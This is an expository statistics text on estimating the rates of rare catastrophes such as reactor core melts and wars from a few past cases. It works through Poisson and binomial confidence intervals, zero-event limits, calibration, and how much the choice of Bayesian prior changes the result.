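# Estimating the rate of rare catastrophes from a few dozen past cases

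## Events, exposure and rates

Estimating the rate of a rare catastrophe means using a record of only a few cases to work out how often, on average, that kind of event should happen. Safety regulators do this for reactor accidents, biosafety specialists for laboratory infections, and political scientists for wars. The basic arithmetic takes one line, but the estimate is difficult because there are few cases and people disagree about which ones to count.

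An *event* is one occurrence that satisfies the classification rule, the written criterion for what counts as a case. *Exposure* is the total opportunity for the event to happen. A hundred reactors that each run for ten years accumulate 1,000 reactor-years, as do ten reactors that each run for a century. The *rate*, usually written λ (lambda), is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. The expected number is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a lifetime could easily pass without an event at a rate of 0.01 a year.

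Fields differ in what they count as an event and how they measure exposure. Nuclear engineers count cases of core damage, meaning damage to a reactor's fuel so severe that the radioactive material it releases could seriously harm the public if it escaped. Biosafety specialists count infections that people catch from the pathogens they handle at work, and measure exposure in laboratory-years of operation. Scholars of international relations count how many contests between a rising power and a ruling one ended in war, so their exposure is the total number of contests rather than a length of time.

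### The point estimate

The simplest estimate of a rate is N/T, the number of events N divided by the exposure T. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) apply it to US light-water reactors in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By the end of 2013, these reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years and had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. The estimated rate is therefore 1/3,840, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

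If a plant loses its outside electricity supply at a rate of 0.05 a year, the average gap between losses is 20 years, but the actual gaps will be irregular. When a rate is very small, the average gap has little practical meaning. At 10⁻⁴ a year, for example, it is 10,000 years, which is longer than any reactor will run. Such a rate is still useful for calculating the probability of an event over a period that people care about, such as the next decade.

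Some specialists doubt that anyone can put a probability on the most consequential events. Alon Orlitsky, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, raised this objection in *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop. Orlitsky cited an exchange between the cryptography pioneer Martin Hellman and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf on the probability of nuclear war in the following year. The two could agree only that the risk was too high, and Orlitsky concluded that the problem has no mathematical solution. Orlitsky and several students had more success with terrorist attacks. They had data on more than 50,000 attacks in some 12,000 cities, and they predicted the next year's numbers fairly well, even for cities with few attacks or none.

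A disagreement between two experts is weak evidence that no answer exists, but the contrast does show a real limit on counting. If an event has never happened, N/T is zero, and hardly anyone would accept zero as the rate of nuclear war. Catastrophes with a few dozen past cases lie between Orlitsky's two examples. They provide enough data to calculate N/T, but too little to trust the result without asking how far off it might be.

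### The Poisson model

To say how far off N/T might be, one needs a model of how a given rate produces different counts. The usual choice is the Poisson model, in which events occur independently at a constant rate. Siu and colleagues spell out three assumptions behind it:

- The process that produces the events does not change over time.
- Whether an event occurs in one period has no effect on the chance of an event in a separate period.
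- The chance of two events at exactly the same moment is negligible.

From these it follows that the probability of exactly k events in an exposure T is

P(k) = (λT)^k × exp(−λT) / k!

where exp(−λT) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λT, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. The average count is λT. Actual counts scatter widely around it when it is small. Take a type of disaster that happens four times a century on average. The formula gives exactly four in only about 20% of centuries. About 9% of centuries will have one or none, and about 5% will have eight or more, with no change at all in the underlying danger.

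Under the same model, short gaps between events are more common than long ones, so even a steady process produces apparent clusters with occasional long lulls. About 63% of gaps are shorter than the average gap. Under the model, the chance of an event next year is also the same after fifty quiet years as after one, so a long lull does not make an event "due".

All three assumptions can fail for catastrophes. Siu and colleagues concede that the rate for nuclear plants does not stay constant over many years, because operators keep changing the plants. They add that a major accident could prompt changes large enough to invalidate the model. The earthquake and tsunami of 2011 damaged three reactor cores at Fukushima Dai-ichi within days, which is hard to reconcile with the other two assumptions. The Poisson model is still the natural first model to use, since it has only one unknown and its failures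 are easy to describe.

### From a rate to a probability

A decision-maker usually wants the probability of at least one event over some period t. Setting k to zero in the Poisson formula gives the probability of no events, exp(−λt). The probability of at least one is everything else:

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Siu and colleagues apply this formula to the whole American reactor fleet. Engineering models of individual plants gave an average rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or 0.005 a year across roughly a hundred reactors. For the next ten years λt is 0.05, so the probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−0.05) = 0.049, or about 5%. When λt is below about 0.1, multiplying the rate by the period is close enough. Over longer periods, multiplying overstates the probability, giving 50% instead of 39% for one century and 100% instead of 63% for two.

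The 5% holds only if the fleet stays as it was when the engineers modelled it, and Siu and colleagues say it will not. Plant studies from the mid-1990s implied a fleet rate about twice as high. Siu and colleagues attribute the later fall partly to safer plants and partly to better modelling.

### Three sources of uncertainty

An estimated rate can be misleading because the number of events depends partly on chance, because the underlying rate is unknown, or because it is unclear which events to count. These three problems are easy to confuse, and more data affects each one differently.

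The Poisson formula describes chance variation in the number of events, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty. This uncertainty would remain even if we knew the rate exactly, just as knowing that a die is fair does not let us predict the next roll.

Because chance can produce different counts from the same rate, an observed count is compatible with many rates. Engineers call the resulting uncertainty about the rate epistemic uncertainty. The American reactor record, with one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, is an extreme example. If the true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the average from the engineering models, the probability of exactly one accident in that period is about 16%. If the rate is sixteen times higher, 8 × 10⁻⁴, the probability is about 14%. The record therefore provides little basis for choosing between the two rates, although the lower one implies a rather safe industry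 and the higher one implies a core damage accident in the United States about every dozen years. Using the standard methods in the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), Siu and colleagues calculated a 90% probability that the rate lies between about 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁴. Such a calculation requires a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before the data are used.

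An estimated rate becomes more precise as the number of past cases grows. If the Poisson assumptions hold and the average count is m, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of m. As a share of the average, that is 50% when m is 4, about 17% when m is 36, and 5% when m is 400. A few dozen cases therefore fix a rate to within about a sixth either way, and several hundred fix it much more tightly. More cases do not reduce the role of chance in future events. A forecaster who knew the true rate, λ, exactly would still face the full Poisson scatter in the next decade's count, which is why Siu and colleagues treat aleatory uncertainty as irreducible.

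Collecting more cases reduces the scatter due to chance, but it does not settle disagreements about what to count as an event. Informed people disagree about whether a partial fuel melt in an experimental reactor is the same kind of event as Chernobyl, and whether three damaged reactors at one site make three events or one. Estimates published after Fukushima used worldwide counts ranging from three accidents to eleven. Suppose a record contains 36 events, a third of them disputed, so that the true count lies between 24 and 36. If the record grows tenfold, with the same rule and the same share of disputes, the count lies between 240 and 360. The scatter due to chance falls from about 17% of the full count to about 5%, but the disputed share is still a third. That share will fall only if someone establishes the facts of the disputed cases or settles on a rule that decides them.

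In a tiny record, chance may cause far more error than misclassified events do. As the record grows, the statistical range around the estimate becomes reassuringly narrow, but misclassification can by then be the largest remaining source of error.

### Calibration and coverage

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given probability p happen 100 × p percent of the time (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). The idea comes from meteorology. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, it should rain on about 80% of days with conditions like tomorrow's (*Classifier Calibration*, 2021). That survey reproduces a 1920 table that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and compares each group's probabilities with how often it rained.

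*Coverage* is the corresponding property of a method for calculating intervals, defined as the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A method for 90% confidence intervals has correct coverage if, over many hypothetical repetitions of history, nine in ten of its intervals contain the true rate. Because history happens only once and the true rate is never known, statisticians check coverage mathematically or by simulating records from a rate they have chosen. Calibration and coverage are connected when the forecast concerns something observable, such as tomorrow's rainfall. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) note in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that one common form of calibration guarantees correct coverage for central prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the outcome itself.

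People also use "calibrating" to mean adjusting an estimate until it matches experience. A weather forecaster can do that because a new outcome arrives every day, but someone estimating the rate of a catastrophe mostly cannot. Suppose one analyst puts the rate of core damage in a national fleet at 0.005 a year, another puts it at 0.01, and a century passes without an accident. The first analyst would have given that outcome a probability of 61% and the second 37%, so it favours the first estimate by less than two to one. None of the original reactors would still be running by then. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats this slow feedback as a central obstacle for forecasts with extreme stakes, since the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve.

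Judging forecasters on many different events at once is only a limited remedy. Allen and colleagues show that a forecast can pass the ordinary checks of calibration and still be wrong about extreme outcomes, because those checks measure overall performance. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses a thought experiment to show how many forecasts such a comparison could require. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. A second knows just as much but never goes below 1%, and so may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The two forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The essay calculates that, under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of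 the better score. The figure is so large partly because the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and a test confined to rare events would need fewer forecasts. Understating a risk can show up at once, because the same rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

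## Confidence intervals for a small count

One core damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years is compatible with a wide range of rates. A *confidence interval* puts limits on that range, using a procedure with a stated coverage, usually 95%. The standard procedure for a Poisson count dates from the 1930s and requires only the count and the exposure, not a prior.

### Finding the limits

The easiest method is to find limits for the expected count, m = λT, and then divide them by the exposure T. Suppose a record contains four events. For any value of m, the Poisson formula gives the probability of four or more events, or of four or fewer. If m were 2, the probability of four or more would be 14%, so a count of four would not be unusual. If m were 1, the probability would be only 1.9%. The lower limit is 1.09, the value of m at which this probability is 2.5%.

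The upper limit is the value of the expected count m at which the probability of four or fewer events is also 2.5%. That probability is 10% at m = 8 and 0.8% at m = 12, and it equals 2.5% at m = 10.24. The 95% interval for the expected count therefore runs from 1.09 to 10.24.

For any observed count N above zero, the lower limit L and the upper limit U are the solutions of

P(N or more events, if m = L) = 0.025

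P(N or fewer events, if m = U) = 0.025

For a count of zero, the lower limit L is zero. Garwood's *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* (1936) tabulated limits of this kind for counts up to 50, and statisticians now call the interval between them the Garwood interval.

Nobody has to solve the equations by trial and error, because the limits are also percentiles of the chi-square distribution, which any statistics package can supply:

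L = ½ χ²(0.025; 2N)

U = ½ χ²(0.975; 2N + 2)

Here χ²(p; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom falls below with probability p. Waiting times connect the event count to this distribution. Exposure is measured in units that contain one event on average. At least N events happen within an exposure of m if and only if the Nth event arrives before m. The wait for the Nth event is the sum of N independent gaps, and twice that sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2N degrees of freedom. The upper limit uses 2N + 2 because "N or fewer events" means that event N + 1 has not yet arrived. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (Porter, 2025) proves the same identity by differentiating both probabilities with respect to m.

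### Four core melts

*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) applies this method to the world's power reactors, which had run for 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011. It counts four core melt accidents, treating the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one accident and leaving out military and experimental reactors.

With N = 4, the equation for the upper limit is

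exp(−U) × (1 + U + U²/2 + U³/6 + U⁴/24) = 0.025

At U = 10.2416 the bracket is about 701 and exp(−U) is about 3.57 × 10⁻⁵, which multiply to 0.025. The equation for the lower limit is

1 − exp(−L) × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6) = 0.025

and its solution is L = 1.0899. The chi-square route gives the same numbers. The 2.5th percentile with 8 degrees of freedom is 2.180 and the 97.5th percentile with 10 degrees of freedom is 20.483, and the limits are half of each.

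Dividing these limits by 14,766 reactor-years turns them into rates. The lower limit is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident per 13,548 reactor-years, and the upper limit is 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, or one per 1,442. The point estimate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about one per 3,700. The interval is lopsided because the upper limit is 6.2 events above the observed count and the lower limit is only 2.9 below it.

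A confidence interval can also be used to test someone else's estimate. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the rate of core melts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which is below Rose and Sweeting's lower limit. At that rate, the chance of four or more accidents in 14,766 reactor-years would be about 0.7%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the study analysed typical American reactors and the record is worldwide. The result also depends on a single accident. With three accidents instead of four, the lower limit would fall to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the interval would include the 1975 estimate.

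### How the interval narrows

The table gives 95% Garwood intervals for the expected count. To get an interval for the rate, divide both limits by the exposure.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Limits as multiples of the observed count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 220 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 4 | 1.09 to 10.24 | 9.4 | 0.27 to 2.56 |
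| 12 | 6.20 to 20.96 | 3.4 | 0.52 to 1.75 |
| 24 | 15.38 to 35.71 | 2.3 | 0.64 to 1.49 |
| 36 | 25.21 to 49.84 | 2.0 | 0.70 to 1.38 |

The first few events narrow the interval most. With one event, the upper limit on the rate is 220 times the lower limit, and with four events it is about nine times. Going from 24 events to 36 only reduces the ratio from 2.3 to 2.0, and it takes about a hundred events to reach 1.5. With a few dozen undisputed cases, the upper limit is about twice the lower, so the estimate is precise enough for many decisions.

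The first event raises the point estimate by a far larger proportion than the upper limit of the interval. Cook points out in *First time seeing a rare event* that the estimate jumps from zero to one divided by the exposure, an infinite relative increase. The upper limit in the table rises by only about half, from 3.69 to 5.57, so someone who had already taken it seriously would have little reason to panic.

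Combining records from several countries or periods can shorten the interval if the underlying rate is the same in all of them. The correct method is to add up the events and the exposures and calculate one interval from the totals. Averaging published intervals is unreliable. Porter simulated an analyst who averages up to 50 results, giving more weight to those with shorter intervals, and found that coverage eventually fell far below the stated level. This happens because lower counts have shorter intervals, so the weighting favours records that happened to have few events.

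### A share of cases

The Poisson interval suits events that accumulate over time. By contrast, each contest between a rising and a ruling power either ends in war or does not, so the number of wars cannot exceed the number of contests. The quantity to estimate is p, the probability that a contest ends in war. The number of wars follows a binomial distribution if the contests are independent and share the same p.

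Clopper and Pearson had already solved this version of the problem by the same reasoning in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). For x cases out of n, the lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or more cases is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer cases is 2.5%. The lower limit equals the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit equals the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x), where Beta is the beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1.

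Suppose that 12 of 16 contests ended in war. The observed share is 75%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 48% to 93%, so the data are compatible with war in anywhere from about half of such contests to nearly all of them. The Poisson interval would be wrong here because the Poisson model allows for more wars than there were contests. Dividing its limits for 12 events by 16 gives 39% to 131%. When the proportion is very small, the two intervals are almost identical.

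### No events at all

When no events have occurred in an observation period T, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit needs calculating. If m is the expected number of events, the probability of seeing none is exp(−m). Setting this to 5% gives m = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 3/T. Garwood's table gives this value of m as 3.00. Medical statisticians call the result the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. For n patients, the upper limit on the risk is 3/n if n is more than about 30.

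When a record of length T contains no events, 1/T is too low to be a conservative upper limit on the rate. If the true rate were 1/T, the expected count would be 1 and the record would still be empty with probability exp(−1), or 37%, so the limit has a confidence level of only 63%. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes analysts who use this limit, replacing a count of zero with a count of one because it is easier and supposedly conservative.

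As a point estimate, 1/T has the opposite fault. Breitung and Maes object that it gives the same estimate for a record with no failures as for a record with one. The rule of three would be an even worse point estimate. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call it overly conservative for that purpose and propose about 1/(2.5n) for n trials without an event.

Adding upper limits together also makes the estimate more pessimistic, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises for combined probabilities generally. If ten sites have each operated for a century without an accident, the rule of three gives each site an upper limit of 0.03 accidents a year, and the limits add up to 0.3. But the ten sites together have also gone a century without an accident, so the upper limit for their combined rate is 0.03.

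For zero events, the table above gives the two-sided 95% upper limit of 3.69 rather than the one-sided limit of 3.00. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, but when the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero and cannot be too high. Breitung and Maes regard the resulting interval as too long, since its upper limit is in effect a 97.5% limit. An analyst may use 3.00 instead, but should decide before seeing the data to report only an upper limit. If the analyst reports 3.00 when the count is zero and the two-sided interval otherwise, a true expected count just over 3 will be excluded about 6% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% interval allows.

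A record without accidents provides little reassurance that the rate is very low. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year requires 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, about twice as many as all the world's power reactors had accumulated by the end of 2011. Fairley (1981), in *Assessment for Catastrophic Risks*, called an accident-free record "of cold comfort" to anyone hoping to rule out a catastrophe, and argued that experience does little to establish a very small probability without the support of strong models and assumptions.

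### Why the normal approximation fails

Many people learn a quicker method, which takes √N as the standard deviation and uses N ± 1.96√N as an approximate 95% interval. This works fairly well for 36 events, giving 24.2 to 47.8, compared with a Garwood interval of 25.2 to 49.8. For four events it gives 0.08 to 7.92, which is too low at both ends. For one event the lower limit is negative, and for no events the interval contains only zero.

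The approximation goes wrong because it uses the same standard deviation, 2.0, at both ends of the interval. The standard deviation would be about 1.0 if the true mean were 1.09, and 3.2 if it were 10.24. The approximation also treats the distribution as symmetrical, although a Poisson distribution with a small mean has a long upper tail.

The errors are serious for anyone estimating a danger. If the true expected count is 3, the normal interval contains it only 80% of the time, and nearly all the failures are intervals that lie too low and so understate the danger. For example, a count of one, which has a probability of 15% in this case, gives an upper limit of 2.96, just below the true value.

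Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found the same sudden drop in coverage for binomial proportions. With a true proportion of 0.005, the coverage of the standard interval climbs slowly to 94.5% as the sample grows to 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592, where the expected count is 2.96. Textbooks often advise using the interval only when the expected count is at least 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can still be as low as about 87% with a minimum of 5 and about 91% with a minimum of 10.

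There are better approximations for people without software. Teaching notes from McGill University give one based on cube roots:

L ≈ N × (1 − 1/(9N) − 1.96/(3√N))³

U ≈ (N + 1) × (1 − 1/(9(N + 1)) + 1.96/(3√(N + 1)))³

For four events this gives 1.08 to 10.24, almost exactly the Garwood interval. The notes recommend the simple square-root method only for three-digit counts.

### Wider than the label

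Statisticians call the Garwood and Clopper–Pearson intervals "exact" because they use the Poisson or binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation to it. Their actual coverage is at least 95%, and often well above that.

The Garwood interval's coverage exceeds 95% because counts are whole numbers. Suppose the true expected count is 5. The interval excludes 5 if the observed count is zero, which has a probability of 0.7%, or if it is 11 or more, which has a probability of 1.4%. If the interval also excluded 5 for the next count on either side, 1 or 10, the error on that side would exceed its 2.5% limit. The total error is therefore 2.0%, and the coverage is 98.0%. With a true expected count of 30, the probability is spread over more counts, so the error on each side can come closer to 2.5%, and the coverage is 95.6%.

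One remedy is to let the two sides split the 5% allowance unequally. Several methods do this and still guarantee 95% coverage. Porter compared them and found that the shortest interval, by Crow and Gardner, can exclude the observed count at low confidence levels. Raising its confidence level can also produce an interval that does not contain the previous one. Other methods give intervals that jump when the confidence level changes slightly. Porter recommends the Garwood interval despite its length, because it is the only guaranteed two-sided interval in the comparison that avoids all these faults.

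Brown and colleagues go further and give up the guarantee. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and argue that 95% should mean *about* 95%. The Wilson interval is one of the methods they recommend for small samples. It contains every proportion for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count, where the standard deviation is calculated from that proportion rather than from the data. Its average coverage is very close to 95%.

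The Wilson interval's coverage falls below 95% for some true values, and it falls furthest when events are very rare. If the expected count is just under 0.18, coverage in large samples is only about 84%, because the lower limit for a single event is 0.18 and the interval lies entirely above the true value whenever an event occurs. Brown and colleagues suggest correcting this with a modified lower limit for the smallest counts.

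Their proposal drew objections in comments published with the article. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is not as bad as too little. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee calculated from the model is also approximate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives the best argument for exact intervals. It notes that some regulators require them, and that the binomial model, unlike most statistical models, often describes the data accurately.

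That kind of accuracy is not available for reactor accidents and wars, so Brown and colleagues have the stronger argument about the guarantee. That does not make the shorter interval a better choice for catastrophes. With four events, the Poisson version of Wilson's method gives 1.56 to 10.29, and Garwood's gives 1.09 to 10.24. The lower limit depends on the method, but the upper limit, which usually matters most for safety, hardly changes. With 36 events, the choice of method scarcely matters, since Wilson's gives 26.0 to 49.8 and Garwood's gives 25.2 to 49.8.

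### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure. If the Poisson model holds, the procedure has at least a 95% chance, before the events happen, of producing an interval that contains the true rate. Once they have happened, the interval from 1.09 to 10.24 either contains the true expected count or does not. Saying that it does with 95% probability requires a prior, and the result is then a *credible interval*.

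The 95% has a meaning even if history does not repeat itself, because Garwood described the long run as a series of different situations in which someone applies the same rule. An analyst who calculates 95% intervals for hundreds of unrelated hazards can expect at most about one in twenty to be wrong, though Garwood added that there is no way to tell which ones. This limit may not hold if the analyst presents only the most alarming results, because the error rate among those could be much higher.

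The calculation also assumes that the length of the record does not depend on the events in it. People often compile accident statistics because an accident has just happened. If a record always ended at the fourth accident, the correct 95% interval would be 1.09 to 8.77. This lies inside the Garwood interval, so the Garwood interval would still contain the true value at least 95% of the time. But the point estimate, four divided by the exposure, would overstate the true rate by a third on average.

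A 95% confidence interval does not allow for mistakes in the count. The core damage counts used after Fukushima ranged from three to eleven. Over a fixed exposure, the 95% interval for the expected number of events is 0.62 to 8.77 if the count is three and 5.49 to 19.68 if it is eleven. Each interval excludes the other's point estimate, although both are calculated correctly from their counts.

The interval is also for the expected count, not the number of events that will occur. Rose and Sweeting calculated an expected 2.99 core melts for 443 reactors running for 25 years, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 7.7. This interval doesn't rule out zero core melts, because if the expected number is 0.82, there is a 44% chance of none. A range for the number of core melts that will occur is called a *prediction interval*. It is wider because it must also allow for the Poisson scatter around the expected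 number.

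## Prior distributions and how much they matter

Analysts use Bayes' theorem to combine a prior with the record. For each possible rate, they multiply its prior probability by the probability of the observed record at that rate, then rescale the products so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior distribution*, from which they read off a credible interval. Two analysts with the same record but different priors will get different intervals. The difference can be large when the record contains one event, but it is usually small when there are a few dozen.

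### Updating a gamma prior

The usual prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and an exposure b. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. The Poisson probability of N events in an exposure T is proportional to λ^N × exp(−λT). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+N−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with shape a + N and exposure b + T. Updating therefore takes two additions.

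The posterior mean is (a + N)/(b + T). This is a weighted average of the prior mean a/b and the observed rate N/T, with weights b and T, so a prior with an exposure of 1,000 reactor-years counts for as much as 1,000 reactor-years of operation. The posterior also gives a forecast. The probability of at least one event in a further exposure t is

1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a+N)

which allows both for chance and for uncertainty about the rate.

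### The rule of succession

The oldest result of this kind, which concerns a share of cases, comes from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He assumed that every value of an unknown probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. It follows that if an event has occurred in x of n trials, the probability that it occurs in the next one is (x + 1)/(n + 2). For 12 wars in 16 contests, this *rule of succession* gives 72%, compared with the observed share of 75%. For no wars, it gives 1 in 18 instead of zero.

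The equivalent for a rate is a uniform prior, with a = 1 and b = 0. The posterior mean is then (N + 1)/T, and after T years without an event, the probability of at least one next year is 1/(T + 1).

Breitung and Maes recommend the uniform prior for records without failures. They point out that its credible intervals have exactly the stated coverage on average, and that the best of them have the shortest average length. But they average with equal weight on every probability from 0 to 1, so their argument assumes the prior it is supposed to justify.

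Quigley and Revie object that a uniform prior pulls the estimate towards its mean of one half, which is far too high for a rare event. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule of succession gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,002, even if engineers had good reason to expect one failure in a million.

### One accident in 3,840 reactor-years

Analysts who do not want to put their own opinions into the calculation often use a "non-informative" prior. There are several, because, as Siu and colleagues note, there is no unique way to define ignorance. Three common choices for a rate all have b = 0:

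- The 1/λ prior (a = 0) gives equal weight to every factor of ten, so a rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ is as likely as one between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.
- The Jeffreys prior (a = ½) is proportional to 1/√λ. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys derived it from a rule that gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with the rate or with the average gap between events.
- The uniform prior (a = 1) gives equal weight to intervals of equal length, so between zero and 10⁻³ it puts 90% of the weight above 10⁻⁴.

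The table applies them to the American record of one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, and to an imaginary record with thirty times as many accidents and reactor-years. Rates are in units of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

| Prior | Accidents | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/λ | 1 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Jeffreys | 1 | 0.46 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.93 | 5.2 | 12.4 |
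| 1/λ | 30 | 1.87 | 2.60 | 3.43 |
| Jeffreys | 30 | 1.91 | 2.65 | 3.48 |
| Uniform | 30 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 3.53 |

With one accident, the choice of prior changes the 5th percentile of the rate about sevenfold and the 95th by a factor of about 1.6. The long accident-free periods make high rates implausible under any of these priors, but a single accident is much weaker evidence against low rates, so the prior has more influence on the lower percentile. The probability of another accident in the next 1,000 reactor-years, about a decade for a hundred reactors, is 21% with the 1/λ prior, 29% with the Jeffreys prior and 37% with the uniform prior.

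The limits that Siu and colleagues published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁴, match the first row. According to their appendix, they used the 1/λ prior, which gives a posterior with shape 1. The Jeffreys prior would have raised the lower limit to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the upper one to 1 × 10⁻³. Their curve is highest at zero and falls from there. This shape depends as much on the prior as on the small number of events, though they attribute it to the number of events. With the uniform prior, the same record gives a curve that peaks at 1/3,840.

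They caution that their curves are only illustrations. They add that non-informative priors suit records large enough to make the prior's shape unimportant, and that most of their data sets are too small for that. They consider their result for six accidents worldwide fairly robust. For that result, switching from the 1/λ prior to the uniform one raises the 5th percentile by 26% and the 95th by 13%.

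These priors are also related to the Garwood interval. Its lower limit is the corresponding posterior percentile under the 1/λ prior, and its upper limit is the one under the uniform prior. An analyst who reports a Garwood interval has therefore already covered the range between the two priors.

### When the count is zero

The prior matters even more when there are no events. American plants have never had a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before nearby residents can get to safety. The 1/λ prior then fails because the posterior's total probability is infinite. Siu and colleagues solved this by assuming that the rate lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻² per reactor-year, which gives a posterior median of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. A lower limit of 10⁻¹² would have made the median about thirty times lower with the same data.

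They also tried a prior with a shape of ½ and a mean of 10⁻⁵, a round number based on past engineering studies. Engineers call this a "constrained non-informative" prior, but its exposure parameter is 50,000 reactor-years, thirteen times the length of the real record. The 3,839 reactor-years without a release therefore lower the mean only from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.93 × 10⁻⁵. The 95th percentile after this update is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ under the Jeffreys prior.

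### Thirty events

With thirty accidents, the three priors give 5th percentiles within 4% of each other and 95th percentiles within 3%. The 1/λ and uniform priors differ the most, and switching from the first to the second adds one to the posterior's shape parameter, exactly as counting one more accident would.

If ten of the thirty accidents are disputed, leaving them out has ten times that effect on the shape. With the 1/λ prior, it moves the 90% interval from 1.87–3.43 to 1.15–2.42, in the same units as the table. For a record of this size, the available time is best spent on the disputed cases.

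This applies only to priors that carry little weight. For the thirty-accident record, the prior with an exposure of 50,000 reactor-years would give an estimate about 30% lower than the Jeffreys prior would.

### Priors from experts and engineering models

For a real decision, Siu and colleagues recommend an *informative* prior, which represents what people already know about the rate. A gamma prior with a shape of ½ and a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the engineering models' average rate, is equivalent to 10,000 reactor-years of exposure. Adding the one accident gives a posterior mean of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and a 90% interval from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. The upper limit is less than a third of the one from the Jeffreys prior, almost entirely because of the models' estimate.

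An analyst who uses an informative prior can also count the same evidence twice. Quigley and Revie point out that experts must state their prior without knowing the data that will update it. But any nuclear engineer asked about core damage today knows about Three Mile Island, and plants and models have changed because of it. Quigley and Revie add that it is hard for anyone to give a meaningful probability distribution for a very small probability.

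An informative prior went wrong in an early estimate of the rate of reactor core melts. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) combined American operating experience with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which they treated as an expert's opinion. The study's distribution for the melt rate peaked at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. After considering the study's critics, they judged that this was probably ten times too low. Their corrected distribution was equivalent to a record of one melt in 6,667 reactor-years. The real record was 310 reactor-years with no melt but a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and they represented it by a gamma prior with a shape of 0.12 and an exposure of 120. The combined distribution peaked at 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, close to the study's original peak despite the tenfold correction.

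Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, explained why 310 reactor-years had nearly cancelled a tenfold correction. A gamma density with shape a has the same form as the Poisson probability of a − 1 events. The prior's shape was 0.12, so it acted like a record of −0.88 melts in 120 reactor-years. Adding this to one melt in 6,667 reactor-years leaves 0.12 melts in 6,787, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. About half of the prior probability lay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, because a gamma distribution with such a small shape has most of its probability near zero and a long upper tail. The tail raised the mean to 10⁻³, which is why Apostolakis and Mosleh had thought the prior was conservative.

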